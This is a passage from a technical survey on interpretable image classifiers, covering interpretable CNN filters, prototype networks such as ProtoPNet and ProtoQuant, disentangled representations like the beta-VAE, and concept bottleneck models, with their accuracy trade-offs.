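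Lowering this loss means lowering two entropies, which measure uncertainty. The inter-category entropy is the uncertainty about whether a picture shows the filter's category, and a filter that fires on both cats and dogs raises it. The spatial entropy is the uncertainty about where the part is. The head-and-leg map raises it because the part is about equally likely to be in either of two corners. Even a cat's left and right eyes may need separate filters, because Zhang and colleagues assume that a shape repeated across an object is more likely to be a texture than a part.

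The method assigns each filter to the category whose pictures activate it most on average, so it needs only ordinary image labels. Training adjusts each filter to reduce the classification error and, with a small weight, the filter loss. The filter loss pushes the filter's map towards the positive template centred on the map's current peak for pictures of the assigned category, and towards the negative template for all other pictures.

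The network also has a mask after each interpretable layer. The mask finds the strongest activation in a map, multiplies the map by the positive template centred there, and sets negative results to zero. On a 3×3 map, this leaves only the peak. The category of a new picture is unknown, so the network always uses a positive template. A cat filter therefore passes on its strongest response even when the picture shows a dog. The same group reused the filter loss in *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks* (2018), for a separate network that explains an already trained one.

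### How much clearer the filters became

Zhang and colleagues modified the image networks AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16. They made each network's top convolutional layer interpretable and added a second interpretable layer above it. The layers below started with weights trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, and the researchers then fine-tuned the whole network. They used three data sets in which people had marked the parts of animals: 30 kinds of animal from ImageNet's 2013 detection challenge, six from Pascal VOC, and the birds of CUB-200-2011.

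Each filter's score is the share of pictures in which it matches the part it matches most often. A match requires an overlap above 0.2, a stricter threshold than the 0.04 used by Bau and colleagues. In networks that recognise a single Pascal VOC animal, the average score rose from 0.35 to 0.65 for AlexNet, from 0.36 to 0.71 for VGG-M and from 0.50 to 0.77 for VGG-16. VGG-S improved less, from 0.26 to 0.39. Location instability also fell, from 0.144 to 0.085 for VGG-16 on the 30 ImageNet animals.

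Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured the effects of the mask and the loss separately in an extended study, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*. For VGG-16 on the Pascal VOC animals, location instability in the top layer was 0.139 in the original network, 0.125 with an ordinary layer added, 0.094 with the mask alone, and 0.096 with both mask and loss. The other three networks showed the same pattern, so the mask accounts for nearly all of the improvement in that layer. The loss did more in the lower of the two interpretable layers, where instability was 0.134 with the mask alone and 0.126 with both.

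The loss also concentrated the activations. In VGG-16, 57% of a filter's total activation fell inside the mask with the loss and 37% without it. In VGG-S, the figures were 41% and 22%. Even with the loss, roughly half of the activation fell outside the supposed part, and the mask removed it. The published overlap scores measure the maps after masking. This is fair because later layers receive only the masked maps, but it makes the filters look purer than they are.

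The researchers also named the parts by hand. About 56% of the filters for cats represented eyes and 33% the nose and mouth, while 75% of the filters for horses represented the torso. The layer is readable, but many filters in one network represent the same part, so it falls short of a layer in which each unit represents a different factor.

### Where accuracy fell and where it rose

Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of task: deciding whether a picture shows a particular animal or something else, and telling several animals apart. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the ordinary network and then of the interpretable one.

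| Network | One animal, ImageNet | One animal, Pascal VOC | Birds, CUB-200-2011 | Choice of six animals, Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.3 → 95.4 | 95.4 → 93.9 | 95.6 → 95.4 | not tested |
| VGG-M | 97.3 → 95.8 | 96.8 → 94.2 | 97.3 → 96.0 | 81.9 → 88.0 |
| VGG-S | 97.6 → 95.6 | 97.7 → 95.5 | 97.2 → 95.8 | 78.2 → 86.1 |
| VGG-16 | 98.6 → 96.7 | 98.7 → 95.4 | 98.9 → 96.5 | 89.7 → 91.6 |

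Accuracy fell in all twelve single-animal comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. These drops are large in relative terms because the ordinary networks made so few mistakes. VGG-16's error rate on Pascal VOC, for example, more than tripled, from 1.3% to 4.6%. The mask seems to cause much of the drop, since versions with the mask but no filter loss were also less accurate than the ordinary networks in all four designs. Adding the filter loss raised accuracy in VGG-M and VGG-S and lowered it in VGG-16.

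When the networks had to choose among six animals, the interpretable versions were 1.9 to 8.0 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary ones. They were also more accurate in five further comparisons, in which the networks answered yes or no for each animal separately, but these are less informative. With 30 animals, a network that always answers no is right 96.7% of the time. The ordinary VGG-M scored about the same, 96.73%, so the interpretable version's 97.99% is an improvement over a weak baseline.

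Zhang and colleagues suggest that clear filters early in training make later learning easier, but they did not test this. The extra layer, which adds about 2.4 million weights to VGG-16, may also explain the accuracy gain. The 2019 study measured location instability in a control network with an extra ordinary layer, but did not report that network's accuracy. The constraints may also have limited overfitting, as the non-negativity constraint in *Beyond Interpretability* did when labels were scarce. If so, the gain should shrink as the training set grows.

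The rise in accuracy is surprising because the inter-category term rewards class selectivity, which lowered accuracy in Leavitt and Morcos's experiments. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues gave their term a small weight and applied it to networks that had already learned general features from ImageNet. Nobody has run the two methods under the same conditions.

When the researchers used the peak activation of one filter at a time to tell birds from random pictures, the average accuracy was 72.1% in the ordinary VGG-16 and 82.4% in the interpretable version. Individual filters had therefore become more useful as well as clearer. But smaller deliberate changes to a picture were enough to fool the interpretable networks. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* attributes this to their reliance on parts and neglect of textures.

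### What the method assumes

The loss allows each filter one peak per picture, so it works as intended only when each picture contains one object. In a photograph of two cats, it would penalize a filter that correctly detected both heads. In the single-animal tests, the researchers cropped each picture to the animal.

The loss also assumes that categories do not share parts. Zhang and colleagues argue that the eyes of dogs and cats appear in different surroundings and can count as different parts. Each category then needs its own filters, so fewer are available per category as categories are added. The top layer of VGG-16 has 512 filters, which gives about 85 for each of six animals and 17 for each of 30. For the 1,000 categories of the standard ImageNet task, there would be about one filter for every two categories. The researchers acknowledge that a large number of categories would require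 either many more filters or some loss of accuracy. In 2017 they planned new filters for parts that several categories share, which would remove this limit.

A filter's part may also lack a name. Training doesn't use part names such as "head", and most filters may come to respond to regions such as the head and neck together, or the place where the torso meets the tail. The overlap score allows for this because 0.2 is a loose match. A person reading the layer has to look at examples and decide what each filter represents.

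Finally, the method applies only to the top layers. Lower layers mostly detect textures, which the templates do not suit, so most of the network remains as hard to interpret as before. Zhang and colleagues also left out residual networks, whose shortcuts add a layer's input to its output and so mix the patterns of different filters. Residual networks and transformers, which also use these shortcuts, have since become the standard designs.

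Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. According to *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025), interpretable compositional CNNs let a filter represent an irregular region with no clear structure. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) places these networks in the same family, along with later work on filters that respond to too many classes. But much of the research on readable image classifiers moved to a different design.

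### Classifying by comparison with examples

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues, 2018) describes ProtoPNet, a network that was designed to compare parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures, called prototypes, rather than to make each filter clear. If the head of a bird resembles the stored head of a clay-coloured sparrow, that counts as evidence for the sparrow.

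An ordinary CNN first turns the picture into a 7×7 grid, with a list of 128 to 512 numbers in each cell. A prototype is a list of the same length, and the network has ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species. For each prototype, it finds the closest of the 49 cells and converts the squared distance d² into a similarity:

similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

With a tiny ε, the similarity is about 0.7 when the squared distance is 1 and about 2.4 when it is 0.1. The score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities. In one example, a woodpecker's head and wing matched prototypes of its species with similarities of 6.5 and 4.4.

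ProtoPNet first trains the CNN and the prototypes together. One extra loss term pulls some patch of each picture towards a prototype of its own species, and another pushes its patches away from the prototypes of other species. ProtoPNet then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training picture of the same species, so that people can look at it. Finally, it adjusts the final weights and shrinks those that count a resemblance to one species as evidence against another. Like the interpretable CNN, ProtoPNet needs no part labels.

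Chen and colleagues compared it with ordinary versions of six networks on cropped pictures of birds, averaging three runs:

| Underlying network | Ordinary accuracy | ProtoPNet accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |
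| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |

ProtoPNet raised the accuracy of the two weakest networks and lowered that of the other four. The interpretable CNN shows a similar pattern on the six-animal task, where VGG-S started with the lowest accuracy and gained the most. A gain over a weak network is poor evidence that a network can have clear layers without losing accuracy, since the constraint may only be compensating for a flaw that a better network does not have.

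When classifying 196 car models, ProtoPNet was within three percentage points of the ordinary networks' accuracy. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy on birds to 84.8%, close to that of the best networks of the time, but tripled the number of prototypes a reader has to inspect.

### Whether people see the same resemblance

ProtoPNet's explanations depend on whether patches the network treats as similar also look similar to the viewer. Chen and colleagues did not measure how clear the individual units were, but they noticed that some prototypes matched patches from many species and usually showed background. They proposed removing these prototypes automatically.

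Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that the agreement can fail in both directions. They changed pixel values in bird pictures by at most 8 steps out of 255, too little for a person to notice. ProtoPNet still classified the species correctly, but it now matched the prototype of a bird's head to the bird's belly, with high similarity.

In a second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species as JPEG files. The trained network matched compressed test pictures to sensible prototypes. When they supplied the uncompressed originals, which look nearly the same to a person, the similarity to those prototypes dropped sharply. The network had learned to use traces of compression, while its explanation still pointed to a part of the bird. This resembles the lipstick example in Zhang and Zhu's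 survey, except that here the misleading explanation comes from a network designed to be readable. Training on altered pictures made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate.

Studies with human participants were also discouraging. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) asked 15 people to judge prototypes for 30 ImageNet classes. The participants judged only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes totally useful for identifying the class, and 20% of those from ProtoTree, a successor that arranges prototypes in a decision tree. *This looks like what?* (2025) reproduces an example from Kim and colleagues in which ProtoTree gave similarity scores of 0.96 to 0.99 to patches that may look quite different to a person.

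Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that Kim and colleagues' study covered only two methods and one data set, and that it asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. They had online workers judge six prototype methods on three data sets, using simpler comparisons. They also found that the rectangles ProtoPNet draws around its prototypes can be misleading. In some cases the network was responding to the background, but the rectangle also included part of the bird.

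Researchers also compare prototypes by purity, which measures how consistently each one lands on the same human-marked part. Purity and accuracy do not rise together. In figures that *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) collects for the bird pictures, ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between species, has an accuracy of 85.5% and a purity of 0.35, while ProtoPNet has 79.2% and 0.44. The paper also shows that a person can repair some impure prototypes. Its method split prototypes that mixed up parts, such as one that combined a bird's head and wing, into two. For the ten prototypes it selected, purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90 with no loss of accuracy.

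### Prototypes on ImageNet

For years, prototype networks did well mainly on images of birds and cars. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) still described matching black-box accuracy with a truly interpretable model as an unsolved problem. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* that learned prototypes usually repeat one another.

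*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the full ImageNet task of 1,000 categories. The method freezes a trained network and learns a vocabulary of typical patch representations from its last layer, with about ten entries per category as a rule of thumb. A new final layer then classifies each picture by adding up evidence from the entries that match. The table compares the method with the original networks and with InfoDisent, an earlier method that also freezes the network.

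| Underlying network | Ordinary accuracy | InfoDisent | ProtoQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 67.8% | 77.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.1% | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.7% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

On ImageNet, ProtoQuant loses from 0.6 percentage points of accuracy with ViT-B/16, a transformer, to 3.0 with ResNet-50. (Janusz and colleagues had to adapt ViT-B/16 to their method, and its standard version reaches 81.1%.) Classifying ImageNet is much harder than choosing among six animals, and the ordinary networks are strong. But ProtoQuant keeps the network frozen, so its middle layers are unchanged. The result shows that the final stage can be made readable on ImageNet with little loss of accuracy. It doesn't show whether the layers beneath could be trained to be readable with a similarly small loss.

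The vocabulary entries are also only moderately clear. On birds, their purity is 0.47, about the same as ProtoPNet's. PIP-Net, which retrains the network to find consistent parts, reaches 0.93 on a finer 28×28 grid, but its purity drops to about 0.34 on the 7×7 grid that ProtoQuant uses. PIP-Net also loses more accuracy. Janusz and colleagues report that, on birds, it is 2.5 points below an ordinary ResNet-50 and 4.1 points below an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny. ProtoQuant is 0.8 points below the same ConvNeXt-Tiny.

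ProtoQuant loses more accuracy when its explanations are shorter. With its whole vocabulary available, it classified 87.8% of the birds correctly on ConvNeXt-Tiny, compared with 88.4% for the ordinary network. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten most heavily weighted entries for each species, accuracy fell to 67.2%, but further training raised it to 86.1%.

*OPAL* (2026) separates prototype methods that work on a frozen classifier from those that are interpretable by design, and places its own method in the second group. EPIC, which it describes as one of the first group, applies an invertible transformation to the channels of the last layer. This is the reverse of Bau and colleagues' rotation. The transformation leaves the predictions unchanged, so EPIC loses no accuracy, but it can only separate what the trained network has already learned.

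## Separating the factors of variation without labels

The interpretable CNN and ProtoPNet both learned from pictures labelled by category. Other researchers tried to get readable units from unlabelled pictures. They assumed that a few independent factors of variation, such as an object's shape, size and position, account for most of the differences between pictures, and they tried to give each factor its own unit. They called the result a disentangled representation.

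These networks do not classify anything, so a loss of accuracy can mean that the network reconstructs its input images less faithfully, or that a downstream model (a second model that works from the network's units) makes more mistakes.

### The β-VAE

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, adapted an existing design, the variational autoencoder or VAE. Its encoder turns a picture x into a short list of numbers z, and its decoder tries to redraw the picture from that list. For each number, the encoder gives a mean and a spread instead of one exact value, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. Training maximises

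L = E[log p(x | z)] − β × KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term, which rewards good reconstruction, is the log of the probability that the decoder gives to the original picture, averaged over random draws of z. In the second term, q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for this picture, and p(z) is a fixed prior in which every number is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The KL divergence measures how far q(z | x) is from p(z). The weight β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that distance, and β = 1 gives an ordinary VAE.

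For one unit with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is

KL = ½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A unit that carries no information about the picture has μ = 0 and σ = 1, and its penalty is zero. A unit that stores a value precisely, with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, has a penalty of 2.3 at β = 1 and 9.2 at β = 4. Suppose storing a small detail this precisely lets the decoder predict ten black-or-white pixels with 95% confidence instead of 50%. The reconstruction term then rises by 10 × ln(0.95/0.5) ≈ 6.4. Storing the detail therefore improves the objective at β = 1 but not at β = 4, where the decoder leaves those ten pixels grey. So a larger β blurs the reconstruction, and the first factors to be lost are those that change only a few pixels.

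Higgins and colleagues reasoned that the same pressure should separate the factors. A network penalised heavily for the information it stores needs an efficient description of its pictures, and if the pictures vary in a few independent ways, that description should have one number for each. Storing the size in two units, for example, would incur the penalty twice. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) likewise describes β as reducing the layer's capacity. The later variants FactorVAE and β-TCVAE target the separation more directly. They penalise only the statistical dependence between units, not the amount of information they carry, so they blur the pictures less.

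To test the method, Higgins and colleagues generated 737,280 pictures of hearts, ovals and squares in every combination of shape, size, rotation and position. They showed the network pairs of pictures that matched in one factor, such as size, and differed at random in the others. In a disentangled network, the unit for size should hardly differ between two pictures of the same size. A simple classifier used the average change in each unit to predict which factor matched within the pairs. It was right 99.2% of the time for a β-VAE with β = 4 and 61.6% for an ordinary VAE. In the β-VAE, single units followed horizontal position, vertical position and size. Two units together encoded rotation, roughly as its sine and cosine, and Higgins and colleagues reported no unit for shape.

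InfoGAN, the image generator in Zhang and Zhu's survey, learns to turn random numbers into realistic pictures. Its training also rewards it when another network can recover some of those numbers from the picture. Higgins and colleagues found that it separated some factors, such as the width of chairs, but was unstable to train and scored 73.5% on their test.

If β is raised too far, the layer can carry fewer numbers than there are factors, and it mixes the factors again. The best value differs between data sets and cannot be found from the training objective. Higgins and colleagues used 5 for chairs and 250 for photographs of celebrities. They recommend choosing β either by computing the disentanglement score, which requires some labels, or by looking at how each unit changes the picture. In both cases, a person who already knows the factors helps to choose the network.

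### Why pictures alone cannot identify the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can separate the factors of variation without outside help. Any two or more independent, continuous factors can be recombined in infinitely many ways into new factors that each depend on all the old ones but have exactly the same distribution. Both sets can generate the same pictures equally often, so a method that sees only the pictures cannot tell which set is the true one.

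Two Gaussian variables are enough to show the idea. Let z₁ be the size of a shape and z₂ its horizontal position, each an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

u₂ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

Each new variable has mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is half the variance of z₁ minus half the variance of z₂, which is zero. Because the new variables are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means they are independent. A scatter plot of many pairs (z₁, z₂) is a round cloud, which looks the same after a rotation.

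If one decoder draws pictures from z, a second decoder can take u, undo the rotation and draw the same pictures, so the pictures give no reason to prefer either decoder. But the units in u mix size and position. Raising u₁ by 1 increases the shape's size by 0.71 and moves it 0.71 to the left. Bau and colleagues similarly rotated AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and they could measure the damage to interpretability only because people had labelled the concepts in their pictures.

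The theorem also covers factors that are not Gaussian. If size and position were uniformly distributed, the cloud of points would be a square. A plain rotation would visibly tilt the square, but one can transform each factor to a Gaussian, rotate, and then undo the transformation, and the points will fill the same square evenly.

Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a method can exploit through its built-in assumptions, or inductive biases, which could explain how the β-VAE succeeded on hearts and ovals. The theorem rules out success without such assumptions. One of them is in the encoder of a standard VAE, which adds noise to each unit independently. If the network needs to store size more precisely than position, the rotated units would need correlated noise, which this encoder cannot produce, so the unrotated version scores better. If both factors need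 the same precision, the two versions score the same and the choice between them is arbitrary.

### Twelve thousand models

To find out how well such assumptions work in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets with known factors. They used six methods, including the β-VAE, each at six penalty strengths with 50 random starts for each strength, and scored every model with six measures of disentanglement. Four of the data sets were standard collections of shapes, cars, toys and simple 3D scenes. The other three were versions of the shapes with random colours, noise, or patches of Munch's painting *The Scream* in the background.

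The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random start explained the remaining 41%. A run with a badly chosen penalty often scored higher than one with a good penalty because it had a better random start.

Locatello and colleagues found no label-free way to identify which runs had happened to disentangle the factors well. Reconstruction error and the other quantities available without labels showed no consistent link to disentanglement. Reusing the best settings from another data set did at least as well as picking a model at random in 59.3% of trials, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The figure was 54.9% when the measure of disentanglement changed too.

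The penalties also only partly worked. Most methods made the random draws of z less correlated, as intended, but the encoder's means, which people normally use as the representation, generally became more correlated as the penalty grew.

The measures do not always agree about which network is clearer. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to over 14,000 models and compared two networks whose units looked about equally well separated. The first network scored 0.66 and the second 0.33 on the mutual information gap, but they scored 0.77 and 0.94 on DCI Disentanglement. The mutual information gap is higher when each factor is stored in one unit, while DCI Disentanglement is higher when each unit stores one factor. The β-VAE that stored rotation as a sine and a cosine would therefore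 score lower on the mutual information gap, because it uses two units for rotation, though both are clear.

### Does separation help a downstream model?

Researchers had hoped that disentangled inputs would let a downstream model learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers to predict the factors from each network's units, using between 10 and 10,000 labelled examples. Networks with higher disentanglement scores usually allowed more accurate predictions on the shapes, but the link was weak or absent on the cars. Even where the link exists, its meaning is unclear, because some of the scores partly measure how much information the units hold, regardless of how they arrange it. To isolate the effect on learning speed, the researchers divided the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000. More disentangled networks did not reliably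 do better on this ratio.

They warned against reading too much into the negative result, because few of their networks were well disentangled. The task was also very simple. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) used a harder task, based on the puzzles in some intelligence tests. The model sees a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing and has to choose among six candidates. In each row, one to three factors stay constant, such as the size and colour of the objects.

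Van Steenkiste and colleagues trained 360 encoders without labels, then froze them and trained ten reasoning models on each. Early in training, the models with more disentangled inputs solved more puzzles, and the disentanglement score predicted success much better than the encoder's reconstruction error. By the end, the link between disentanglement and success had largely disappeared, and reconstruction error was the better predictor. With enough examples, a network can learn to use units that mix several factors, but it cannot recover information the encoder has discarded.

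The advantage was clearest in the first 20,000 training steps, but at 32 new puzzles a step, even this early stage covered 640,000 puzzles. The test also suits disentangled networks unusually well, because the puzzles' rules are about the same factors that the encoders try to separate. Even so, the pattern matches the one in *Beyond Interpretability*, where clearer features were most useful when good labels were scarce.

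### The cost of a frozen encoder

Klein, Carvalho and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings*, measured a loss of accuracy on ordinary classification. They trained a β-TCVAE with ten units on about 98% of each data set without labels. They then froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on its ten units, using the remaining 2% with labels. For comparison, they also let the classifier's training adjust the encoder. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on retina scans showing healthy eyes or one of three diseases.

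| Data set | Frozen, β = 1 | Frozen, β = 4 | Encoder free to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.82% | 93.33% | 96.12% |
| Retina scans | 59.72% | 54.80% | 82.84% |

The drop with stronger disentangling, which is the difference between the first two columns, is 1.5 points on the digits and 4.9 on the scans. The drop on the digits is clearly real because the runs varied so little. The runs on the scans varied more, and the drop there is only about twice its standard error.

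The last column is much higher, but the gap does not measure how much accuracy disentangling alone loses. Klein and colleagues froze the encoder because further training on the diagnosis would let the units mix again. Freezing lowers accuracy even without an attempt to disentangle. With β = 1, which here amounts to an ordinary VAE, the frozen encoder was already 23 points behind on the retina scans. Most of the 28-point gap at β = 4 therefore comes from making the classifier rely on ten numbers that the encoder learned to produce for redrawing scans, without any information about the diseases. Measuring the effect of disentangling alone would require training the encoders on the diagnosis with the penalty still in force and changing only β.

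In return for the lost accuracy, Klein and colleagues could check what the classifier relied on. Many of the retina scans had been cropped in a way that identifies the patient, which a network could use as a shortcut. The units showed that the classifier relied mainly on one unit that followed the brightness of the outer retina and one that followed its curvature, although a standard heat map of important pixels had suggested that it used the cropping. The units were still far from perfectly disentangled. One combined the cropping with the rotation of the image, and another combined it with many other features. In a set of chest X-rays, no unit captured the printed markers that other networks had used as a shortcut, because the markers were too small for the encoder to keep.

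### Ways around the theorem

The theorem applies only to methods that use single, unlabelled pictures, and a very small amount of extra information can help. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, labelled the factors in 100 or 1,000 pictures from each of four data sets. A hundred labels, about one picture in 7,000 for the simple shapes, were enough to identify the well-disentangled networks among many trained without labels. The method still worked when the researchers replaced a tenth of the label values with random ones, or sorted each factor's values into at most five bins. Using the same 100 labels during training gave better results than using them only to choose a network. Concept bottlenecks use far more labels, covering every concept in the layer.

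Pairs of pictures can replace labels altogether. Two video frames taken a moment apart usually differ in only a few factors. For example, a robot's elbow may have moved while its shoulder and the lighting stayed the same. In the Gaussian example, such pairs distinguish the original units from the rotated ones, because if only the size changes between two pictures, one of the original units changes but both of the rotated units do. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proved that such pairs identify the factors, up to their order and scale, even if nobody says which ones changed. The proof requires unlimited data, a known number of changes per pair, and enough variety in which factors stay the same.

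The practical method estimates how many factors differ between the two pictures in a pair. It compares the encoder's output for the two pictures unit by unit, treats the units that differ least as shared, and averages their values across the pair. The decoder then reconstructs both pictures using the same values for the shared units, so the remaining units have to encode whatever differs between the pictures.

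The resulting networks were consistently more disentangled than those trained on single pictures, and the researchers could choose good ones without labels, using only reconstruction error. In most cases β = 1 worked best, so with the right data, separating the factors did not require the heavier penalty that blurs the pictures. More disentangled networks also helped downstream classifiers cope with unfamiliar combinations. For example, a classifier trained only on red objects could better recognise the shape of a blue one.

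These results come from favourable conditions. Locatello and colleagues built their pairs from known factor values instead of taking them from real video, although one of the five data sets consisted of photographs of a robot arm. They compared their networks mainly with other disentangling methods. Their experiments do not show how much accuracy a user would lose by using one of these networks instead of a classifier trained directly for the task.

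The remaining approach uses single unlabelled pictures and makes stronger assumptions about how the factors produce them. A model is identifiable if the data determine its factors. Earlier proofs of identifiability covered restricted cases, such as mappings from factors to pictures that preserve angles or small distances. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) extends them to any mapping with an orthogonal Jacobian. In such a mapping, the vectors of pixel changes produced by slightly changing each factor are at right angles to each other.

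In the Gaussian example, this condition rules out the rotated units unless size and position alter the picture by exactly the same amount. Let a be the list of pixel changes for size and b the list for position, with a and b at right angles. The rotated units produce the changes (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. Their dot product is half the difference between the squared lengths of a and b, so they are at right angles only if a and b have the same length. Real factors may not satisfy the condition, though. In photographs of faces, growing older and going grey lighten some of the same pixels.

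*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes statistical identifiability, where different training runs arrive at the same representation, from structural identifiability, where the representation matches the true factors. Earlier work often treated the two as one. The paper proves that a broad class of models is approximately identifiable in the statistical sense. Much of the remaining difference between runs is a linear mixing of the units, which independent component analysis (ICA), a method for unmixing signals, can largely remove after training. With further assumptions about how the data are generated, the unmixed units also match the true factors.

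If ICA keeps all the dimensions, this recipe need not reduce accuracy, for the same reason that EPIC's invertible transformation need not. But ICA works only when the underlying signals are not Gaussian, so it could not undo the rotation in the example of size and position.

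## Layers trained to match labelled concepts

Separating the factors in single unlabelled pictures requires assumptions about them, but labels remove this difficulty. If someone has recorded the wing colour of every bird in the training set, the designer can assign a unit to wing colour before training and then train it to match the record. However, someone has to label the factors, and the method cannot find a factor that nobody thought of.

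*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design in which a program first predicts a set of named concepts, then makes its final prediction from those concepts alone. Researchers had built such programs by 2009, but ordinary deep networks soon became more accurate, and people concluded that readable concepts reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues tested whether this was still true when the concepts formed a layer inside a deep network.

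### Two losses and three ways to train

Koh and colleagues convert an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept. The part of the network up to and including this layer is g, and the rest is f. For an input x, the network predicts the concepts ĉ = g(x) and then the label ŷ = f(ĉ). The concept loss measures how far ĉ is from the human concept labels, and the task loss measures how wrong ŷ is.

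In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from the pictures, while f separately learns to predict the final label from the true concepts. Only when the network is in use does f have to work with g's imperfect predictions. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

task loss + λ × concept loss

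With λ close to zero, this gives an ordinary network whose units need not match the labelled concepts, while a very large λ makes it approach sequential training. At values in between, training on errors in the final prediction also changes the concept units, which can come to match their labels less closely if this makes the final prediction more accurate.

### A cost on birds but not on knees

Koh and colleagues tried all three schemes on two tasks. The first was to identify which of 200 bird species a photograph showed, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The attribute labels were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same attributes. The second task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten features that radiologists had scored, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint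 space. The error on the X-ray task is the root mean square error, a typical distance from the right grade that gives large mistakes extra weight.

| Network | Birds: share misidentified | Knees: error in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Ordinary network, concepts as a side task | 16.2% | 0.425 |

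On the bird task, the bottleneck network was between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network, depending on the training scheme. On the knee task it did no worse than the ordinary network, and with two of the schemes it did slightly better.

The network in the last row is the fairest comparison because it learned from the same concept labels but did not have to base its prediction on them. The joint bottleneck is 3.7 points worse than this network on birds, and its advantage on knees shrinks to 0.007, which is within the variation between runs. Most of the apparent gain on knees may therefore come from the extra labels.

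The knee task suits a bottleneck unusually well, because radiologists use the same ten features to assign the grade. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found that a predictor given the true values of all ten had an error of only 0.16. The hard part is reading the features from the X-ray, and an ordinary network has to do something similar. On birds, the bottleneck got about 3% of the attributes wrong, or three or four out of 112 for a typical photograph. That may be enough to confuse two similar species.

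Koh and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which the concepts and the label are noisy linear functions of the input, and the concepts contain everything the label depends on. They compared the excess error of an independent bottleneck, meaning its error beyond what noise makes unavoidable, with that of a direct prediction. With k concepts, d input numbers, and noise variances σ_C² for the concepts and σ_Y² for the label, they found that for large training sets

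excess error ratio ≤ ((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With ten concepts, 1,000 input numbers and a label ten times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is at most 0.11/1.1, or a tenth. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, the bound rises to about a half. A bottleneck should therefore help most when the input is large and the concepts are few and much less noisy than the label. This fits the knee result, in which a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data matched an ordinary network trained on all of it.

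The bottleneck also helped when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training and then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misidentified 48.2%. Many species share attributes such as black wings, so each attribute appears against many backgrounds in training, and the network is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

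### Letting a person correct the concepts

If a radiologist sees that the network has mistaken a blemish on the X-ray for a bone spur, she can change that concept's value, and f will recompute the grade. An ordinary network has no unit that a person could correct in this way. Koh and colleagues simulated radiologists' corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true values from the data set. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

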